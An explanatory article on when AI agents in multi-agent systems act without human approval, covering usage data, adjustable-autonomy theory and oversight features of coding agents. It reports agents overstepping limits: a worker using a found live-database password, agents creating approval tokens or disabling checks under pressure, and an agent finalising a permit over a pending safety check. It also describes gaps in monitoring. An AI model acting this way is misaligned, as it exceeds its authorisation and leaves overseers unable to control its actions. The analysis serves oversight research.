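# How AI agents act on their own in multi-agent systems, and what this means for oversight

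## Terms, and how often a single agent stops to ask

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the task, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and repeats until it judges the task complete. The model produces only text, and the software around it carries out the actions. This software lets an agent alter a customer database, whereas a plain chatbot could only describe how to do it. A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, share files or divide a task.

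One practical reason organisations run agents in groups is that departments automate their work separately, and the work overlaps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. Once agents send each other work, a person who used to instruct one agent and read its answer has several to oversee, and some of the agents' instructions come from other agents. Whether these agents still wait for a human decision is an empirical question, but the evidence is easy to misread without a few distinctions.

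Sources define "agent" differently. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, uses the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an agent must have tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message to another agent. The narrower definition suits questions of oversight better because permissions apply to actions.

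### A billing update with four agents

Suppose a company wants to update its billing software to handle a new tax rule. An engineer gives the job to a lead agent, also called a supervisor or orchestrator. The lead splits the job among three workers, called subagents in many products. One rewrites the tax calculation, one converts the customer records to a new format, and one writes and runs tests. The lead then collects the results and reports to the engineer. The company is the principal, which means the agents act on its behalf and must follow its instructions, which here come through the engineer.

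Agents in such a system delegate mostly by writing prompts. In Weber's orchestrator-worker design, the central agent breaks the task into subtasks and configures each worker's prompt, and the workers may run at the same time. A worker may therefore know what the company wants only from the central agent's paraphrase. If the engineer wrote that the live database was off limits and the central agent left that out, the worker that converts the records never receives that restriction.

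The three workers are peers. The test worker can ask the tax worker to change how amounts are rounded, but it has no formal authority to order the change. A peer may also come from outside the team, such as an agent the finance department uses to send invoices. Some systems have no lead, and the agents divide the work among themselves and coordinate through a shared message board, votes or auctions. Others have a central agent that does very little. In Weber's router-worker design, the central agent only matches each request to one of a fixed list of tasks and calls the worker responsible for it. The lead in the billing example decides much more, since it defines the subtasks itself.

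### Granted autonomy and unrequested initiative

Suppose the engineer permits the agents to edit the billing code and a test copy of the customer database. The task and those permissions make up the scope. She switches off the prompts that would ask her to approve each command, goes home, and finds the work finished in the morning. The agents ran for nine hours without a human, and all nine hours were granted autonomy, meaning that a person deliberately configured the agents to act without asking.

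In a variant of this example, the worker that converts the records finds, two minutes into the job, that some customers are missing from the test copy. It also finds the password for the live database in a settings file and uses it to fetch the missing rows. No instruction or approval covered that, so it is unrequested initiative, though it took only seconds. A three-minute run may include such an act even if a nine-hour run does not. Long unattended running time is therefore evidence of how much freedom people gave the agents, not that the agents went beyond it, although a longer run does offer more occasions to do so.

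An assessor can estimate granted autonomy without running the system. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score it from the orchestration code (the program that runs the agents), based on the impact the agents can have and the oversight the code provides for. Such an inspection might reveal that a worker can access the live password, but whether the worker will use it is a question about behaviour.

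Three measurements help show how far an agent acts on its own. An observer can count how often the agent stops to ask, per task or per stretch of work. They can compare the log of its actions with what the task authorised, to check whether it stays in scope. They can also trace whose instruction it followed for each action: the engineer's, the lead's, a peer's or nobody's.

How often an agent asks, whether it stays in scope, and whose direction it takes can vary separately. A worker that asks the engineer ten questions about invoice layout and then opens the live database has asked often but still left its scope. A tax worker that changes the rounding because the test worker told it to has stayed in scope and asked nobody, but it took direction from an agent with no authority to give it.

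### The single-agent baseline

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on how often deployed agents stop to ask, using data from two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where the researchers could link requests and follow whole sessions. The second is the public interface (API) through which customers build their own agents on Claude. From the API, the researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one command or one file edit) and examined each in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude classified it, and the researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

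In Claude Code the unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

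The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had driven it, there should have been a jump at each launch, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes also contributed. The company's internal figures also suggest this. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. That may well be right, but it concerns the autonomy users grant, and the length of a turn does not show whether the agent did something the user had not authorised.

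Turn length can also understate unattended work when several agents run in parallel. If each of the three billing workers needs 30 minutes, together they record a 30-minute turn, while a single agent doing the same jobs one after another would record a 90-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that subagents and faster models shorten turns, that harder tasks lengthen them, and that the data show only the net result.

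Approval is a more direct measure of the autonomy people grant agents. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Each request is an approval gate, a point where the action cannot proceed until someone permits it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can switch the gates off or use a mode in which a classifier approves actions for them. In the February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

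Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

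The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Their habits may be a poor guide to those of an occasional user who turns on automatic approval. Users can interrupt only while they are watching, so the billing engineer's interruption rate is zero while she is asleep, whatever the agents do.

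A single agent working with a user also makes clarification stops, meaning it pauses on its own to ask the user a question. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Human interruptions also became more frequent with complexity, but they rose more slowly, and on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

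The protection gained when an agent stops to ask depends on what it asks about. The table below lists the most common reasons agents stop and the most common reasons people interrupt them. Claude classified these reasons from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
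| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Requests for access or approval make up 23% of the stops. Most of the rest concern information or preference. In the billing example, asking which of two invoice layouts the engineer prefers and asking whether a worker may use the live database would each count as one stop, although only the database question protects the scope. None of the leading reasons people interrupt the agent is clearly that it exceeded its permissions, though "excessive" could cover some such cases. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop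 at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it stops.

The API data are coarser. Claude judged that a human took part in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. It also judged that 80% of all calls had at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible.

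Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and addresses somewhat different questions from the February measures. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

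This comes closer to showing whose instruction an agent acts on. But the scheme allows for only two deciders, so a choice that a lead agent made for its worker would presumably count as Claude's. The June data also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which would include many unattended jobs.

In an October report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who did nothing but watch could therefore give each hour of agent work only ten minutes. Press accounts of the report cite an 80% figure for waiting but disagree about what it measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, writes that 80% of session delays result from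 agents waiting for human input. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says that agents spend 80% of all session time waiting, which is a far larger claim. On either version, interactive agents at Anthropic still waited for people in 2026, and the waiting noticeably slowed their work.

### What the baseline cannot show about groups

In the February study, a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks the user a question, or is interrupted. A worker asking its lead a question does not end the turn. Turn lengths and the number of clarification stops could therefore be the same whether a team's workers consult the lead constantly or never.

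Multiplying a single agent's rate of asking by four is therefore not a sound way to estimate how often the billing team will ask the engineer a question. The team might ask her more often because four agents run into more ambiguities, or less often because workers can ask the lead questions that a single agent would have asked her.

The API data have a different gap, because Anthropic cannot reliably join separate requests into one session and has limited information about how customers assemble their agents. If the company had built its four agents on the API, the lead's calls and the workers' calls would appear as unrelated entries. The query to the live database might look like any other database query. The classifier also tends to find humans where there are none, so it might label a prompt the lead had written for a worker as a human's instruction.

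The study's autonomy scores do not measure scope either. Claude rated clusters of tool calls from 1 to 10 by how independently the agent seemed to operate. Routine checks of whether a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, but an agent running these checks may be doing exactly what somebody set it up to do.

Agents also affect one another, which is a larger difficulty. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The mechanisms they list include shared weaknesses in agents built on similar models and a tendency of agents to reinforce each other's errors.

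Both could affect how often agents ask. If the tax worker misreads the new rule, a test worker that runs on the same model may misread it the same way and write tests that pass. Neither agent then sees any sign of trouble that would prompt it to ask the engineer. We can't tell from the February data how often this happens, because they contain no comparison of the same agent working alone and in a team.

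### How common lead-and-worker designs are

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. A year later Anthropic described multi-agent systems that operate for hours, whereas many of the most sophisticated agents of the previous year had run in a single conversational thread. In October 2026 Weber reported that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, a loop of reasoning and acting that delegates work to subagents. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists subagents among the features of both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the lead-and-worker arrangement now comes with the standard tools, at least in software development.

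How often people use it is less clear. Weber cites a 2025 analysis of case studies from one agent-building platform, in which orchestrator-worker and router-worker designs were the most common among deployed multi-agent systems. But published case studies are not a random sample of deployments, and Weber says her own collection of 22 systems does not support claims about frequency.

Usage data do not settle it either. In Anthropic's June report, testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together account for 5% of interactive Claude Code sessions. That figure includes only sessions with one of those activities as their main purpose, so it misses sessions in which the agent used a subagent while doing something else. Business Today reports that within Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to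 22% in spring 2026, but a company that builds agents is probably well ahead of most others in using them.

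## Why an agent stops waiting when others depend on it

Suppose the worker converting customer records in the billing example does not know whether to include closed accounts. It can ask the engineer, but she has gone home, and the test worker cannot start until the records are converted. If the first worker waits for her answer, both workers sit idle. If it guesses, both can continue, but possibly with the wrong records. A single agent faces the same choice, but its waiting delays only its own task. In a team, waiting delays more work as more agents depend on the result, although the question is no easier to answer.

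Researchers studied this trade-off as "adjustable autonomy" long before language-model agents existed. The term covers systems that vary how much they decide for themselves, for example by handing a decision to a person and later taking it back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) argues that earlier methods were mostly designed for one agent and one user. Those methods either handed the decision over and waited, or let the agent decide alone, and they did not account for how a late answer would harm the agent's teammates.

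### The Electric Elves

The evidence came from a system the researchers used themselves. The Electric Elves, which long predate language models, were software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Ten members of a research group relied on them heavily from June to December 2000. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which tracked the user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch.

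Friday's hardest decision was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually had better information than Friday, but might not reply when asked. While Friday waited for a reply, the other attendees, who heard about changes of plan through their own Fridays, could already be waiting in the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers both what to do and when to ask. When the learned rules called for asking, Friday waited indefinitely, and colleagues who had gathered for the meeting wasted their time. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not replied within five minutes. This helped at first, but once the assistants ran around the clock they made some serious mistakes:

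- One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to choose.
- Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. It had generalised from too few examples, and acted when the limit expired.
- One of the assistants postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
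- The Friday that volunteered its user for the presentation also wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, again because it had over-generalised.

A single time limit suits few decisions because reply times vary widely. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies do.

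### Planning the whole sequence

The solution was to plan beyond the first request. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of steps in which the agent can hand the decision to someone, take it back, or change the arrangements with its team to allow more time. The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it. Scerri and colleagues write H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change of arrangements. HDA means that Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, and decides alone if there is still no reply. The early version always followed H(5)A, where 5 is the time limit.

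To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever then has control, and W(t) is how much the team has lost by waiting until t. The formula averages quality minus this loss over all possible decision times. If the agent asks a human and takes the decision back at time T, the integral up to T uses the quality of the human's decision. The remaining term is the quality of the agent's own decision minus W(T), all multiplied by the probability of no reply by T. Postponing the meeting has its own disadvantages, but it slows the growth of W.

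The agent should take control back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds how much better the human's decision would be than its own. Whether this ever happens depends on how the loss grows. For the meetings, Scerri and colleagues assumed that it grows exponentially, so waiting forever always turns out badly. In their figures for a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone has a utility of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely has −277, and asking first, then deciding alone if no reply comes, has 41.9. But if the loss grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask is also right to keep waiting, because the tradeoff is the same every hour.

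The improved Friday used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty that calculates the best action for every situation the agent may encounter. For each meeting, it covered 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Each postponement carried a larger penalty than the last, and Friday could not postpone a meeting a fourth time. Users could also set hard constraints, such as forbidding Friday to act alone five minutes before a meeting.

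None of the four mistakes recurred after the change. Over seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. These results support the method only modestly, because the developers were reporting on a system they used themselves and had no comparison group.

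Scerri and colleagues also recalculated Friday's plan while varying how much weight it gave to keeping teammates waiting. As this weight rose, the plan had Friday ask its user in more situations at first, and then in fewer. Friday had less reason to ask when the weight was low, because its mistakes then did little harm. When the weight was very high, Friday could not risk a slow reply, so it acted alone even though its decisions were poor. An agent may therefore stop asking even while it pursues exactly the team interests that its designers specified.

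### A worked example with waiting peers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the billing worker's guess about closed accounts has a 0.9 probability of being right, and an error causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from acting now is 10. The engineer always answers correctly and takes two hours on average. The reply time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the worker has already waited. Each idle peer adds a loss of 2 per hour. With n waiting peers, the expected loss from asking is therefore 2 × 2 × n, or 4n.

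| Waiting peers | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice if the guess is 90% reliable (acting costs 10) | Better choice if it is 70% reliable (acting costs 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 8 | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 12 | Act | Wait |
| 7 | 28 | Act | Wait |
| 8 | 32 | Act | Act |

At 90% reliability, the worker should wait if it has two peers but act if it has three, even though it is equally unsure in both cases and the engineer is equally likely to reply. A developer who tested the worker alone, or with one peer, would see it ask and might reasonably expect it to do the same in a larger team.

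Suppose the worker believes its guess is 90% reliable when the true figure is 70%. It should wait with up to seven peers, but it acts once there are three, so its overconfidence leads to the wrong decision with three to seven peers. The mistake is worst with three peers, when the worker accepts an expected loss of 30 from errors to avoid a loss of 12 from waiting. With seven, it accepts the same expected loss to avoid a loss of 28. With one or two peers, overconfidence doesn't change the decision because the worker waits either way.

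The result assumes that an error does the same damage whatever the size of the team. This may well be false, because peers that build on wrong records have to redo their work. If each waiting peer adds 40 to the loss from an error, the expected loss from acting is 10 + 4n. This is always more than the 4n lost by waiting, so the worker should wait however many peers depend on it. More dependants therefore favour acting only if their idle time outweighs the expected rework, and an agent that counts the idle time but overlooks the rework will act too readily.

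### When the human may be absent

So far the engineer always replies eventually, and the worker has no reason to stop waiting once it has started. After three hours of silence, the expected remaining wait is still two hours. Suppose instead that the worker is only 90% sure that she is available at all. If she is, her reply times are as before, and if she is not, she never replies. Silence is now evidence that she is absent. After t hours without a reply, the probability that she is available is

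0.9e^(−t/2) / (0.9e^(−t/2) + 0.1)

The probability that she is available falls from 90% at the start to about 85% after one hour. With two waiting peers, delay costs 4 an hour. A reply arrives at an hourly rate of 0.5 times the probability that she is available, and it saves the expected error cost of 10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as 5 times that probability exceeds 4, or the probability is above 80%. It reaches 80% after about 1.6 hours, when the worker should act. With one waiting peer, the threshold is 40%, and the worker should wait for about 5.2 hours.

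When the worker with two peers acts, there is still an 80% chance that the engineer is there and would answer if it waited longer. The worker acts because the chance of an answer no longer justifies the delay, even though it has not established that she is gone. If an agent gave humans only a short time to veto an action, they would be even more likely to be available when it acted.

Overconfidence also makes a worker act too early. If its guess is 70% reliable, a worker with two peers should act after about 6.4 hours, but one that believes the guess is 90% reliable acts almost five hours sooner.

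### When an error cannot be undone

Suppose a wrong guess deletes the only copy of the closed accounts, and we count that as a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from acting now is 1,000. If the engineer is certain to reply, the worker should wait even if 249 peers are idle. But if there is a 10% chance that she is absent, the worker with two peers acts after about 14 hours. The error is a hundred times as bad as before, but the wait is only about nine times as long, because the probability that she is available falls almost exponentially and is below 1% by then. The worker would therefore act during an unattended weekend. Assigning a large loss to a harmful error can delay an irreversible action without preventing it.

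The worker gets into this position because it can only act or keep its peers waiting. The Electric Elves could also change the arrangements (D). Suppose the billing worker can release its peers to other work at a one-off cost of 20. When acting costs 10, it still costs less than releasing them. When acting costs 1,000, the worker should release its peers after about 5.2 hours and leave the accounts alone until the engineer returns.

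A hard constraint, like those the Elves' users set, is simpler still. It rules out the action no matter how many peers are waiting or how accurate the worker estimates itself to be. This seems the better choice for irreversible actions, because an overconfident agent could otherwise act on a wrong estimate of its own accuracy.

The calculation also treats the engineer's reply only as information. If the task does not authorise deletion, the agent also needs her permission, and deleting the accounts without it is unrequested initiative even when the agent's guess is right. The expected-utility formula has no separate term for permission, so a designer has to add one, either as a penalty or as a constraint.

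### Several agents, one human

The worked example assumes that the engineer takes two hours to reply on average, but several agents may be asking her at once. Scerri and colleagues noted that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them, but left the problem for later. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) addresses a related problem involving many drones and few humans. In its design, a piece of software carries the decision around the group and either obtains human input or decides by itself.

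*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents queuing for one human's answers. Each agent lacks one piece of information for its task. In each period it can search existing records, do work that does not depend on the answer, or submit a question. The human is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. If two tasks have no other work left and only the human can resolve them, the less urgent one waits an extra 1/a periods on average, where a is the probability that the human is available in a given period. If a = 0.5, the second agent and any peers waiting on it are delayed by an average of two more periods.

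In this model, an agent that many others depend on would face a high penalty for delay, which makes it worthwhile to keep searching for the answer. In one example, an agent that has already asked gives up searching after five failures. If the penalty is four times as high, it gives up after seven. Pressure from waiting peers therefore need not make the agent guess, as long as the answer may be in the records.

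Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the human can answer while the agent works. The billing worker could ask about closed accounts at the start and convert the open ones while it waits. This would delay the test worker less than asking at the end.

The study tested the approach with agents running on gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, which chose suppliers in sets of four purchases. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, agents under a policy that ignored the queue asked four questions per set and never searched. Under the coordinating policy, they asked 3.0 questions and searched 3.6 times per set, and costs were 11.2% lower on average, though this varied widely across the ten sets. Because the policies decided when the agents asked, and the agents could not act on a guess, the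 study gives no evidence on whether a language model left to itself would wait.

### Experiments with language models

A direct test would keep the question and the human the same and vary only the number of peers waiting. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with language-model agents. The cost-of-waiting model may therefore explain why agents in teams act without being asked, but this remains unproven.

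The closest experiment tested single agents with more and less engaged users. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, which resembles waiting for an absent approver, the agent had to deploy new software, but the release manager had not issued the required approval token. The agent could either stop and report this, or break the rule by creating the token itself or disabling the check.

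The researchers varied how hard they pressed the agent to finish. In the persistent version, they told it not to stop until the work was fully done, and the software reminded it, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop early. Across three open-weights models (models whose parameters anyone can download), this raised the share of runs with a violation from 38.9% to 68.8%. In the one commercial model they tested, the share rose from zero to 27.1%.

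Lee and colleagues then kept the persistent instructions and added a scripted user who spoke at set checkpoints. When the user asked the agent to justify its last action, the violation rate in the open-weights models fell to 41.7%. The rate was 65.3% when the user said they trusted the agent and told it to keep going, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no user. Lee and colleagues group this trusting user with a silent user and one who only agreed, and report a combined rate of 53.7% for these "quiet" users.

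The grouping hides a difference, because the published figures imply that the silent and agreeing users each had a violation rate between 47% and 49%, much closer to the questioning user than to the trusting one. With 144 runs per condition, their gap of five to seven points from the questioning user could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expressed trust is risky than that silence is. A silent user even led to fewer violations than no user, perhaps because every condition with a user also paused the agent for sign-off before its first change to a file or database.

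When no user was present, instructing agents to keep written notes on the basis for each decision also cut violations, from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models that received the instruction. However, one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the notes in all 48 runs and broke the rules exactly as often as before.

The persistence result fits the idea that pressure to finish makes agents act, and peers held up by an unfinished task might add similar pressure. But the billing worker in the calculation acts because its guess is probably right. In the persistence tasks, every way of finishing broke a rule, so a better estimate of its own accuracy would not have helped the agent. The user's silence was also simulated. The agent received a line saying the user had not responded, but no real time passed and nobody else was waiting.

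*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated case in which people are waiting while an agent handles a building permit. A simulated user points out that the occupancy deadline is close. The agent checks the records, which show that a fire-safety reinspection is pending and that the supervisor has not confirmed the closeout. After two more messages urging it on, the agent finalises the permit anyway. The user both mentioned the deadline and pressed the agent to go ahead, so the case cannot show which of the two mattered.

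Automated judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe across all the scenarios, but these cover sixteen types of risk, so the figure is weak evidence about delay in particular. The researchers ran every scenario under each of two prompts, one telling the agent it was trusted to operate independently and the other warning it about prohibited actions. The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most kinds of risk, which is consistent with the effect of the trusting user in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

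It is also unclear whether language-model agents weigh the downsides of waiting. The model does not run between messages, and it may have no information about how much time has passed unless the software supplies a timestamp. After an unanswered question, the agent can act only when something runs the model again, such as a timer or a message from a peer. Reminders from waiting peers would therefore give the agent more chances to act without an answer, even if it never weighed those downsides.

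An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of idle peers and the number of reminders independently. It would also need to record how the agent proceeded if it didn't wait. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask but proceed at once. It also distinguishes agents that point out the assumptions they proceed on from agents that treat those assumptions as established. The engineer who returns in the morning can find and correct a guess much more easily if the worker has flagged it.

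## How a supervising agent changes who decides

So far the billing worker has had to either ask the engineer or act on a guess. If it has a lead agent, it can ask the lead instead. The lead is available all night and replies quickly, so the test worker spends less time idle. However, the engineer may never find out that there was a question, and the lead may not know what she wants any better than the worker does.

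### How an instruction travels down

Suppose the engineer uses Claude Code. Early in the conversation she mentions that auditors will need the closed accounts. Later she asks the lead to convert the records and stay out of the live database, and the lead starts a worker for the conversion. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the worker begins with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account). That window doesn't include the engineer's conversation or the files the lead has read, so the worker gets the remark about the auditors only if the lead repeats it in the task message.

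Written rules are more likely to reach workers. Most workers automatically load the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold a team's standing instructions. Two built-in workers, Explore and Plan, skip these files to keep research fast and cheap. If one of them must follow a particular rule, Anthropic advises users to repeat it when they ask the lead to delegate, but the lead still writes the message the worker receives. The exception is a fork, which sees the user's own words because it inherits the lead's whole conversation.

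By default, workers can start their own workers, up to three layers below the main conversation. An instruction to the lowest layer is therefore paraphrased three times. Suppose, for illustration, that each paraphrase has a 95% chance of preserving the restriction on the live database. A third-layer worker would then receive the restriction about 86% of the time. A deny rule in the settings doesn't depend on paraphrasing, because the software applies it to both the lead and the workers.

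### How a question travels back up

Suppose the worker finds closed accounts with no tax code and doesn't know whether to convert them. In Claude Code, the lead has a tool for asking the user questions, but ordinary workers don't get it, even if their configuration lists it. The worker can finish and put the question in its report, and in some sessions it can also message the lead while it works. The lead may answer from the conversation, guess, or ask the engineer. If the question comes from a third-layer worker, every agent above has to pass it on for it to reach the engineer.

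In Claude Code's Manual mode, a worker's permission requests go directly to the engineer, without involving the lead. When the worker reaches an approval gate, the prompt appears in her main session with the worker's name on it. She can deny that one action and let the worker carry on. If she approves it for the rest of the session, her approval also covers the lead.

A worker can therefore ask the engineer for permission to run a command, but it can't ask her what she wants when it is unsure. If she has already approved the conversion script and the worker decides to drop the accounts with no tax code, she sees no prompt about the decision.

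Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that by default the agent has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace, and that an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask. Codex workers inherit the sandbox. According to OpenAI, a worker's request can appear while the user is looking at another thread, and the user can open the worker's thread before answering. Opening it gives the engineer some of the context she lacks because she did not write the worker's instructions.

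Claude Code also has an experimental feature in which a lead works with "teammates", each running a full session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says that users can message any teammate directly, so a human can correct a teammate's task without going through the lead. If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate has to make a plan and ask the lead to approve it before changing anything. The software approves the request immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but neither an agent nor a human has assessed the plan.

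The table shows what happens when an agent needs a decision. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

| Decision needed | User present | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action, Manual mode | The user answers a prompt | The software denies the action unless something configured beforehand approves it |
| Claude Code action, auto mode | The classifier decides, and prompts return after repeated blocks | The classifier decides, and the agent keeps working after a block |
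| Codex worker's request for a new approval | The user answers a labelled request | The action fails and the parent agent's workflow receives the error |
| Claude Code teammate's plan | The software approves it at once | Not applicable, because teams need an interactive session |

In an unattended Codex run, the sandbox still applies, but the lead agent decides how to respond to the error. It can report the failure, drop the subtask or tell the worker to find another way.

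### How many questions the human sees

Suppose eight workers take 40 actions each and ask a question about 2% of them. That makes an average of 6.4 questions per job. If the lead answers 90% of these, the engineer sees only 0.64 per job, or about two every three jobs, even though the workers are as uncertain as before.

If the questions arise independently, the workers raise none in only about one job in 640. But the engineer receives no questions in 53% of jobs, so she can infer very little about how sure the workers were from a night without questions. If 95% of the lead's answers are right, it still gives about 29 wrong answers per 100 jobs. The engineer would see 64 questions from those 100 jobs, but none of the wrong answers.

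Without this filtering, an engineer with ten such teams would face 64 questions each time they all ran a job, and she would probably answer them slowly or carelessly. The lead can often settle questions of fact as well as she can, especially if the answer is in the conversation.

Requests for permission are different because the lead cannot grant access or approval that the engineer has not given. In Anthropic's single-agent data, 23% of clarification stops were requests for access or approval. If the workers' questions have the same mix, about 1.5 of the 6.4 are requests of this kind. The lead passes only 0.64 questions to the engineer, so even if all of those are permission requests, it settles more than half of the permission requests itself. If it chooses which questions to pass on at random, it settles about 1.3 of the 1.5. To send the engineer every permission request, the lead could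 answer at most 77% of all questions. The share of questions a lead answers is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless we also know which questions it answers.

### From human approval to classifiers

Even when a permission prompt reaches a human, they may not read it. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, though this doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests may be fine. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a more direct test, an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions.

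According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The engineer therefore gets fewer permission prompts and probably fewer questions.

The mode automatically allows most file reads and edits inside the project. Most other actions, including starting a worker, go to the classifier, a second model. In Anthropic's description, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks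 in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user.

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked ordinary actions by its employees, and how often it missed two kinds of dangerous action. The first kind is "overeager" actions, which are real cases where an agent that was trying to help did something nobody had asked for. The second is synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the organisation.

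| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
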